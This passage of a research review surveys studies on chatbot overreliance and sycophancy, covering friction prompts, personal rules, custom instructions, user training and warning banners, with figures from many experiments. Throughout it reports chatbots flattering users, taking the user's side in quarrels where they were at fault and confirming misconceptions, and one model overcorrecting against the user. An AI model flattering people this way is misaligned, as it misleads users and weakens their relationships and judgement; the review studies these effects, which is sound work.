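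| Timer Lockout | Restricts access | Shows the answer for 15 seconds at a time and blocks copying | 1.21 |
| Less is More | Reshapes the output | Gives one sentence per turn | 1.38 |
| Elenchus | Reshapes the output | Replies only with questions | 2.25 |

People rated ownership, or how strongly they felt the writing was theirs, on a five-point scale. Ownership averaged 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot, and all six frictions raised it. All six also increased workload and writing time. A paragraph took a little over three minutes with the ordinary chatbot and about six and a half with Think Multiplier.

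The frictions improved memory less consistently. After an interview and 50 sums to clear their short-term memory, participants tried to reproduce what they had written. They scored 0.38 out of 1 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for the one they had written alone. Every friction except User Echo clearly improved recall, and Elenchus improved it most, to 0.78. Only Elenchus and Less is More clearly helped people tell their own sentence from three decoys. Neither of those designs gives users a complete paragraph. User Echo requires people to contribute an idea but then gives them text they can paste, which may be why they remembered less of it.

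Participants soon found ways around the frictions. With Think Multiplier, one participant padded prompts with repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. With Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout, people asked for answers short enough to take in before the text disappeared, or stopped using the chatbot and wrote the paragraph themselves. Other adaptations were closer to what the researchers wanted. With Less is More, one participant built the argument in steps, asking for a thesis statement, then a claim, then evidence.

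The same friction could help or annoy users, depending on what they needed. One participant liked how Elenchus's questions suggested directions to think in. Another had already chosen a position and wanted facts to support it, so more questions hindered them.

These results do not show whether friction stops people accepting wrong answers, because the topics needed no research and the study did not test accuracy. The rise in ownership is unsurprising, since people who do more of the writing will feel more ownership of it. Writing without the chatbot gave people the strongest sense of ownership and the best recall, and on average it took less time than any of the six frictions. Someone who wants those benefits when writing a short paragraph on a familiar topic would do better not to use the chatbot. The case for friction is stronger in longer tasks where the chatbot can supply information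 the user lacks.

### Wrong answers accepted and right answers refused

To find out whether friction improves judgement, researchers have to count how often people accept bad advice and how often they refuse good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) did this with 400 people. Participants answered difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar. They answered alone, saw advice prepared with GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers deliberately included plenty of bad advice, and half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

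One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with highlights on the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer themselves. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer.

| Form of advice | Logic: used good advice | Logic: resisted bad advice | Jars: used good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
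|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% | 91% | 15% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 91% | 22% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 93% | 23% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 63% | 67% | 43% |

(For the jars, "used" means that the person moved their estimate towards the advice by any noticeable amount.)

Leaving out the final answer had the clearest effect. When people in the jar task had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, they resisted bad advice almost three times as often, but they also used much less of the good advice. By these figures, the extra step leads to more right decisions than wrong ones only if more than about 46% of the advice people disagree with is bad. For most questions, today's chatbots are wrong far less often than that.

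The reminder did better on the logic questions. It improved the overall balance between good advice used and bad advice accepted, even though it took almost no effort to read. It had no clear effect on that balance in the jar task, and none of the versions significantly changed how many questions people got right in the end. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomised trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

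Everyone in this experiment had already answered alone, which Bo and colleagues note is itself a form of cognitive forcing. The results therefore show what further friction adds, but not whether answering first helps. Other studies offer a little evidence on that. Chen and Gero cite a study by Zhi and colleagues in which people who started a task alone showed stronger critical thinking if they had enough time. In a trial with doctors, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved diagnoses whether it gave the first or second opinion, so doctors didn't have to decide first to benefit.

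An invented example shows how a prompt can reduce overreliance and still leave a user with fewer correct answers. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Without a prompt, a user accepts 88 of the right answers and eight of the ten wrong ones. Assume, generously, that she finds the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one. She then has 88 + 2 = 90 correct answers. With a prompt, she is more suspicious and accepts 81 of the right answers and four of the wrong ones. Her overreliance has halved, but she has only 81 + 6 = 87 correct answers.

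If the chatbot got only 60 of the 100 right and she accepted the same proportions, the prompt would raise her total from about 67 to 78. Prompting on every answer therefore makes less sense as chatbots improve. Some mistakes also matter more than others. Catching one wrong answer about mixing two medicines could matter more than rejecting dozens of good restaurant tips. That favours using prompts only for a few high-stakes questions.

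Physicians also sometimes reject good advice and accept bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of answers right alone and 82.6% with a language model's help. They took the model's advice 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and resisted it 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. A prompt that only made them more cautious about the model's advice would lead them to accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice, so a useful prompt would have to help them tell the two apart.

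Asking people to examine the AI's reasoning might slow them down. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

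The group asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference was statistically clear only in comparison with the "what if" group. No question was clearly better than clicking "Proceed" at helping people catch errors or avoid needless doubts about sound drafts. In a further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants, the assumptions question appeared to make people less accurate. But people also appeared to do better on the tasks with planted errors, the reverse of the raw results, so the analysis may have labelled its outcome the wrong way round. The experiment is weak evidence that one question works better than another, and it doesn't establish whether any question is better than none.

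Giving only part of an explanation has had clearer results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in two experiments, one with 264 people finding the shortest route through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar.

Some people may need a reason to check an answer more than they need a pause. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice almost eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought and followed the advice less often and got more answers right, but they still rarely admitted that they didn't know. A prompt could offer "I'm not sure yet" as a choice alongside accepting or rejecting an answer, though these experiments didn't test that.

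### Using the same prompt every day

After a few days, people may respond to a friction prompt without thinking, as many do with cookie notices. Bo and colleagues discuss this problem, known as alarm fatigue, and expect fixed reminders to work best for new or occasional users, but they did not test this. Buçinca, Ghosh, Chen and their colleagues could not have detected it either, because their sessions lasted between about 15 minutes and an hour. Even so, one of Chen and Gero's participants was already padding prompts with repeated letters.

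One remedy, suggested by Bo and colleagues, is to show prompts only when errors are especially likely, but the software would need a way to detect those cases. Another option is a single message at the start. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed people in India and the United States a chart of an AI's supposed values on matters such as trust and religion. On average, people who saw the chart let the AI write about 20% less of their essays than people who did not. The 149 participants wrote two short essays each, soon after the chart appeared, so the effect may not last. Gao and colleagues measured how much of the text came from the AI and how distinctive the text was, which does not show whether the essays were more accurate.

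People would also have to leave the prompts on. With Buçinca's 30-second wait, someone who asks a chatbot 40 questions a day (an invented figure) would spend 20 minutes a day waiting. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a review of more than 100 studies that found people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. People may also not prefer the most useful prompt. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues found the "what if" question more helpful, but those who answered it missed more errors than those asked about assumptions.

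Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to control the friction themselves. One liked the idea of a chatbot that asks questions during study but wanted to be able to turn the questions off when writing. ChatGPT has offered a similar option since July 2025 called Study Mode, which takes users through a problem step by step instead of just giving the answer. An optional mode lets people choose different help at different times, but like any soft limit, it is easy to drop. The people most willing to leave it on may be those who already enjoy thinking, and a student can turn it off the night before an essay is due, when she is most likely to paste in an answer unread.

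Users might tolerate a display more easily than a prompt that blocks them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) introduces a writing tool that shows people, as they type, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. The tool seemed to make writers more aware of what they were borrowing, but only four people tried it, and the study didn't test whether their judgement improved.

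### When the answer flatters

Friction prompts work best when the answer contains something the user can check. A user who stops to think may remember that a date is wrong or notice that a sum doesn't add up. But when a man has quarrelled with his sister and the chatbot tells him his anger is understandable, he has no such fact to check. If a prompt makes him give his own view first, he will probably write that she was unreasonable, and the chatbot will then agree.

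Deciding before seeing a chatbot's answer is much less useful when the chatbot flatters the user. Buçinca and colleagues expected the design to make people think mainly when the AI disagreed with them, because they would want to know why. A flattering chatbot repeats the user's own opinion, so the user has no disagreement to think about.

Users who type their own view into the chat could make matters worse. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* warns that chatbots are sensitive to how people frame a question and may reinforce a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis. Doctors' input can have the same effect, according to *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026). User Echo also passes the user's draft to the model, although it first asks the model for constructive feedback. A user who wants an independent answer would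 be safer writing their own view on paper, but that is closer to a personal rule than to a prompt built into the chatbot.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices solved problems with either a highly sycophantic chatbot or a less sycophantic one. Both groups brought similar numbers of misconceptions to the chatbot and relied on it about equally often. But the highly sycophantic chatbot confirmed many more of the misconceptions, so more of that group's reliance was misplaced. Friction that made both groups use the chatbot less would not have corrected the misconceptions.

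A pause could give someone time to notice a chatbot's flattery, but noticing it may not make them trust the chatbot less. In an experiment reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. They rated the chatbots as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy and convincing. Their donations did not differ from those of people who received no advice, so trusting a sycophantic chatbot doesn't always change what someone does.

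According to *AI Watchdog*, nobody appears to have tested cognitive forcing against manipulative tactics in longer chatbot conversations. Some evidence suggests that the right question can help with factual errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which questions that made users reason about an answer helped them spot flawed claims. For the man and his sister, a better question than "What do you think?" might be "How would your sister describe the argument?" It would at least make him consider a side of the story he hadn't told the chatbot.

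## Personal rules, custom instructions and training against flattery and error

The man who quarrelled with his sister could make it a rule always to ask a chatbot how she would describe the argument. He could also word his questions more neutrally, take a lesson in using chatbots well, or give the chatbot standing instructions to challenge him. These measures cost little, need no special software and work with almost any chatbot. But he has to start them himself, whereas a friction prompt appears whether he remembers it or not.

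### Four personal rules

A personal usage policy can be as short as one sentence. These four rules are typical, and each has an obvious way of failing.

| Rule | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before asking | Adopting the chatbot's answer for lack of one's own | The user types the view into the chat, and the chatbot repeats it |
| Don't use a chatbot for conflicts with people | Hearing only that one is in the right | The user doesn't see "make this message firmer" as part of a conflict |
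| Check any claim before acting on it | Acting on a plausible error | The claim seems too obvious to check, or the user checks it with the same chatbot |
| Ask for the case against | One-sided encouragement | The chatbot gives weak objections, and the plan seems to have passed a test |

Figures from Anthropic partly support the second rule. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes the company's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people wanted personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The other three-quarters of the relationship conversations showed no sycophancy, so someone who follows the rule gives up a lot of reasonable advice. This loss matters most to people who have nobody else to ask.

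Some students already use chatbots this carefully. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) surveyed 382 students at an American university and classed 34% as "strategic" users, who restrict what they hand to AI and evaluate its output. They scored lowest on the survey's measures of success, but those measures mostly covered what students had achieved with AI's help, so people who used it less were unlikely to score well. Because the survey only describes habits, it can't show whether a heavily dependent student would write better after adopting the same rules.

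To find that out, researchers would have to ask a randomly chosen half of a group of chatbot users to adopt a rule, then check whether they kept it and whether their decisions improved. It isn't clear whether anyone has done this. Buçinca and colleagues tested something like the first rule, but their software enforced it. The South Korean diary study had no comparison group.

### Turning a rule into a plan

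Getting people to intend to follow a rule may be easier than getting them to follow it. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, ran a randomised trial with about 600 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. Some saw a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, some saw a set of images, and a comparison group saw neither. On a five-point scale, people's intention to ask riskier health questions averaged about 3.1 in the comparison group, 2.7 after the images and 2.4 after the animation. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change, so they seem to have learned to distinguish between the two. But the trial measured only intentions, and people might act differently when they have a worrying symptom.

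One remedy for this gap between intention and action is an if-then plan, which ties an action to a particular moment, such as "If I want to ask who was right in an argument, I will ring Sam instead." The moment should then bring the action to mind, so the person doesn't have to decide each time. In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. This means that a randomly picked person with a plan does better than one without about 68% of the time.

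The benefit could easily be smaller for chatbots. Plans seem to work better for starting something than for stopping. In a 2011 review of studies on diet, Marieke Adriaanse and colleagues found an effect of 0.51 for eating more healthy food but only 0.29 for eating less unhealthy food. The rule "ask for the case against" adds a step, whereas "don't use a chatbot for conflicts" requires overcoming a habit. A plan also depends on the person noticing the moment when it applies, and being too easily persuaded is much harder to notice than opening a packet of biscuits.

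### What ChatGPT users try

People can also give their rules to the chatbot through custom instructions, which are standing requests that a product such as ChatGPT applies to every new conversation. These are borderline user-side tools, like the friction designs that reshape a chatbot's output.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit between July and December 2025. Some users detected ChatGPT's flattery by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, and others by asking a rival chatbot the same question. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussions concerned prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy.

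Many users gave ChatGPT a critical persona, for example by telling it to challenge faulty reasoning. Others set explicit constraints, such as a short list of phrases it could use to begin a reply. Some tried to word their questions neutrally, without hinting at the answer they hoped for. When these methods failed, people skipped over the compliments, moved to another chatbot or stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

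A neutral question should leave out the user's opinion, but it can also leave out evidence that should be kept. One user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that they felt unwell after eating one and asking whether it was an allergen. The neutral wording hides the user's suspicion, but it also omits the symptom, which is the most important fact.

The forum posts don't show which methods work. Users couldn't compare their conversations with the same ones without the method, and OpenAI was changing ChatGPT over the same months. Users also tended to judge by tone. One found that beginning an instruction with "Be" instead of "You are" made ChatGPT sound like Alexa, but a chatbot that sounds curt can still approve a bad plan. Another reported that custom instructions had made ChatGPT push back, but the study's numbering suggests that the same person also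 wrote about switching to Grok, so the instructions may not have been enough.

### The same claim as a statement and as a question

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, have tested wording directly. Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Don't Tell*, began with 40 debatable yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine. They paired each question with ten statements that made the same claim or denied it, with varying degrees of certainty. Following their pattern, the man could type either of these:

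- "I am convinced that it is wrong to leave a brother's birthday dinner early."
- "Is it wrong to leave a brother's birthday dinner early?"

GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to every version ten times. Two AI graders then scored the replies from 0 to 15 for flattery, excessive agreement and similar habits. Replies to questions showed almost no sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The effect grew as the user sounded surer, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced". (Most replies scored low, though, with a median of 1 out of 15.)

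Few people will reword every message, so Dubois and colleagues also tested ways of getting the chatbot to do the rewording. The estimates below come from their statistical model. Lower numbers mean less sycophancy, and only the differences between them matter.

| What happened to the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The model simply answered | 1.13 |
| The model answered with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
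| The model turned the statement into a question, then answered | 0.16 |
| A second model turned it into a question first | −0.55 |

Rephrasing clearly reduced sycophancy more than the plain instruction did. Attributing the opinion to someone else, by having the model change "I believe" to "the user believes" before answering, reduced it only slightly, and by less than the plain instruction. Asking on behalf of "a friend" may therefore not help much.

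Some of the benefit of asking questions could come from how the replies were scored. A reply to a question has no stated opinion to agree with, so it may score lower for agreement even if its advice is the same. The experiment also used single messages on subjects without a clear right answer. Dubois and colleagues don't know whether the effect lasts through a long conversation, in which the user will probably reveal their opinion anyway.

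*Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute's plain-language summary of the study, advises users to ask whether something is true instead of saying that they believe it. It also suggests that developers build the rephrasing step into their products. To avoid having to remember to rephrase, a user could try a custom instruction such as "Turn my claims into neutral questions before you answer," although the researchers tested the step only in their own set-up.

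### A question can still give the answer away

Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 20 everyday decisions. These ranged from minor ones, such as what to call a cat, to more important ones, such as which job to take. Parikh asked about both options in each decision, and the models could answer only yes or no.

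The models answered yes to plain questions such as "Is Luna the better choice?" 48% of the time on average. When the user first said "I've settled on Luna", agreement rose by an average of 24 points, with increases in 105 of the 106 models. The message still ended in the same question, so ending with a question does not prevent the added agreement if the user has already announced a decision.

When users added "right?", as in "Luna is the better choice, right?", older models tended to agree slightly more, but most newer ones agreed less. The same newer models still readily agreed with users who said they had settled on a name, so they had not stopped being sycophantic. Parikh concludes that the models were responding to the form of the request and not to the wish for approval behind it. If so, a wording that works on today's chatbots may not work on later ones.

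Sounding unsure didn't prevent agreement either, which still averaged 68% when "maybe?" replaced "right?". This seems to conflict with what Dubois and colleagues found about certainty, but the two studies measured different things. "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" can mean that Luna might be the better name, and a model can reasonably agree with that about either name. Dubois and colleagues graded full replies, which can include doubts and qualifications.

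The models' agreement also depended on what the question included. They said yes to "Should I go with Luna?" 71% of the time. Parikh asked about both options, so the models approved an average of 1.42 out of two and must have approved both at least 42% of the time. When the user gave both cats' names and asked whether Luna was the better choice, the models agreed 31% of the time. The lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate, because some of the "no" answers were refusals to choose. But someone deciding between two jobs has good reason to describe both without saying which one she prefers.

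### Telling a chatbot not to flatter

The most obvious custom instruction is "don't be sycophantic". It helped in the study by Dubois and colleagues but has been unreliable elsewhere. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) added hints to debatable questions and compared how often a model said yes when the hint favoured yes and when it favoured no. Their score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between those two rates. If a model says yes 80% of the time when the hint favours yes and 8% when it favours no, the ratio is 10 and the score is 1. A score of 0 means the hint makes no difference.

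Bhalla and Gligorić told six models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence them. This lowered the sycophancy score for some models but raised it for Llama 4 Scout. The instructions helped least when the user sounded most certain, which is when sycophancy was generally strongest.

A more detailed instruction worked better. The model had to identify what the user was suggesting, consider what it would say if the user had suggested the opposite, and work out an answer without the hint before giving its final one. With ten worked examples to follow, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 to 0.02 when the user sounded most certain. A score of 1.40 means the model was about 25 times as likely to say yes after a hint towards yes, so the instruction almost removed the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored −0.37 with the instruction, meaning it was less than half as likely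 to say yes after such a hint. A user could ask "What would you say if I believed the opposite?", but Bhalla and Gligorić did not test this short version.

Overcorrection is a particular problem in personal disputes. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on disputes in which the user was one party. Telling Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, not to be sycophantic had little effect. The same instruction made GPT-4.1 side against the user. If the man's chatbot did this, it would side with his sister because he was the one asking, which is no fairer than siding with him.

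A user asking about a quarrel might do better to describe it as one between two people, A and B, without saying which one he is. The chatbot then can't favour him simply for being the user, although the way he tells the story may still favour him.

### Three attempts at training

Training could help people in situations that no rule covers. But three experiments had quite different results, partly because they trained people for different problems.

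In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles. Each came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and half of the solutions were wrong. Beforehand, 19 pupils spent an average of about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The other 17 read only the general introduction.

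Pupils who read the full text accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19%, a statistically significant difference. On average, they correctly accepted or rejected ChatGPT's solution on 4.6 of the eight puzzles, compared with 5.0 in the other group.

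The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. It would have needed about 250 pupils per group to reliably detect a fall in overreliance of the size it found. However, the researchers excluded five pupils who spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, probably about a fifth of those who received it. The result therefore leaves out pupils who skim the text, whom a school handing it out couldn't exclude.

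In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested training aimed specifically at chatbot flattery. They asked 60 adults with little chatbot experience to rank items by usefulness in imaginary survival situations. For each situation, participants ranked the items themselves, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final version. Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI and sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts, while the other learned to keep personal assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

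The training against sycophancy cut by about three quarters the odds that GPT-4o would put a mistaken item in the same position as the user did. But GPT-4o was no less likely to include the item somewhere in its advice, and participants' final rankings did not improve. For example, if someone stranded in a desert wrongly ranked a compass second, GPT-4o might move it to fifth after the training, but the compass would still take the place of something more useful.

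The comparison group had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment can't show what the whole lesson achieved. It does show a problem with forming a view first, because everyone did so and people who began with worse rankings got worse advice. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have repeated users' ideas partly because they were already in the conversation, rather than out of sycophancy. If so, asking it to be more critical might not stop the repetition. This is another reason to keep one's own view on paper until the chatbot has answered.

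The most encouraging results come from a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not. In the workshop, pupils practised judging prompts, evaluating a chatbot's answers and deciding whether to continue. Two days later, both groups solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information.

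Pupils from the workshop used 52% of the incomplete prompts unchanged, compared with 67% in the other group. After using one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, compared with 10.3. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop group may already have been better at science. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and their results could have changed the averages.

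### Why the results differ

The French pupils had two hours of practice, while the Estonian pupils had a few minutes of reading. The French pupils also had a live chatbot, so they could apply the workshop directly. The Estonian pupils had read advice to write clear prompts and ask the same question several times, but they couldn't do either with a screenshot.

Some of the mistakes were also easier to see than others. If a prompt leaves out half of a science problem, the answer is likely to be vague or miss the point, and a pupil can tell by comparing it with the exercise. A wrong solution to a maths puzzle looks much like a right one until someone works through it. In the survival task, the mistake was the participant's own idea, so GPT-4o's advice probably looked like confirmation. Clerc and colleagues did not try to teach pupils to detect sycophancy or check facts elsewhere, so their success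 doesn't show that a workshop can help with either.

General suspicion doesn't seem to help. *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes experiments in which people classified images while an AI gave them increasingly bad advice. Encouraging them to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to make it worse. Similarly, the text mainly led the Estonian pupils to reject more good answers.

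### Remembering the rule when the answer seems right

Personal rules and training both have the weakness that people must apply them just when the chatbot has made them seem unnecessary. The shop owner may sincerely intend to ask for the case against any big decision, but if Claude has just called her plan for a second shop excellent and given her four good reasons, asking for objections will feel like a formality.

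The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives figures for how strong this effect can be. They apparently come from the experiment mentioned earlier on "I don't know" answers, in which the AI was usually wrong. With AI, the share of answers where people admitted they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%, and the share they got right fell from 27% to 9%. Paying people for accuracy raised these shares only to 8% and 16%, so wanting to be right was not enough to make most people doubt the advice.

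Knowing more about AI may not solve this. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* covers a study in which people who knew more about AI overestimated their performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. People don't always learn from bad experiences either. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 315 conversations that university students had with ChatGPT during quizzes in autumn 2023. Students who used it badly on one question often did so again on later ones, although most were new to ChatGPT and may have learned since.

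A rule probably works better if it doesn't depend on feeling doubtful. "Check anything I'm unsure about" fails when a confident answer removes the doubt, but "Check the leaflet before I take two medicines together" still applies because the person has the packets in front of her. Similarly, the man could decide never to send a message about a quarrel on the day he writes it. To follow that rule, he only has to notice that he is about to press send, even if he misses the chatbot's flattery.

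## Warning users that a chatbot flatters them

Users may forget the rules they set for themselves, but a label above the chat could remind them every time that the chatbot tends to take their side. Users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026), so pointing it out seems sensible. A label is also easy to add, and some legislators want chatbots to carry one. But it will help only if users who know the chatbot flatters them can discount the flattery.

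### What flattery does to someone in a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured the harm that a warning about flattery would have to prevent. They first tested how often chatbots flatter by giving 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

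They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four quarrels adapted from the forum, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how right they thought they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise make amends.

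| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

(The numbers are differences in points between people who got the flattering reply and people who got the critical one.)

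One short conversation still had an effect when people discussed real quarrels, though a smaller one, perhaps because people already have firm views about conflicts they have lived through. People in the live chats also trusted the flattering chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

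The second experiment gave an early sign that a warning might not work. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower, but the flattery influenced them just as much.

### Three weeks of flattery

One conversation can't show how confiding in a flattering chatbot affects someone over several weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports on a three-week study of 1,364 people. Most of them discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest had no chatbot.

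By the end, people who used the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of seven, an effect of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent no less time with others, so a record of how often they saw friends would not have shown the change. The researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so replication is more important than usual.

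Satisfaction may have dropped because people compared their friends with the chatbot. People with the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the chatbot. With the flattering chatbot, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop. In a separate experiment from the same paper, people who had just talked to a flattering chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem (by 0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough (by 0.26 standard deviations).

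Many people like a flattering chatbot, which may also limit the effect of a warning. When 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while people who chose the challenging chatbot tended to value its objectivity. Someone who chooses a chatbot for comfort may not care much that it isn't objective.

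### Flattery compared with no advice

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with one that disapproved of what people had done, so their results combine the effects of flattery and criticism. They didn't include a neutral version because people often read a neutral reply as mild approval. The three-week study's researchers compared flattery with neutrality in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, flattery had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

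In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared flattering advice with no advice. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Each person first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one told to be more sycophantic.

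The ordinary chatbot flattered people, offering 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. But people who talked to it moved away from that leaning, and the gap between people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite. The more sycophantic chatbot reduced this benefit but still did not push people further apart than deciding alone.

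This is probably because the advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the flattery. The ordinary chatbot made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on questions with a correct answer. A warning that led people to ignore such advice could therefore do harm. A family quarrel may be different, because the chatbot has only the man's account of his sister and few facts to add.

Chatbots that flatter less can be less pleasant to use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of a chatbot. People found the version told to put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. It was more likely than the ordinary version to lower their confidence in their opinions, but the four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their minds.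 Only about 50 people used each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Three banners above the chat

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of a warning. It uses the live-chat method from the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues. In the study, 2,610 people talked with a flattering chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict. The only difference between conditions was the banner that stayed above the conversation.

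One group saw no banner. A second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning plus a statement that this has "negative impacts on people's social relationships and well-being". The table gives each banner's effect compared with no banner, in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

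| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Warning about flattery | Warning about flattery and its harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its morals | No clear change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Belief that it was objective | No clear change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Intention to use it again | No clear change | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling understood and cared for | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
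| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to make amends | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

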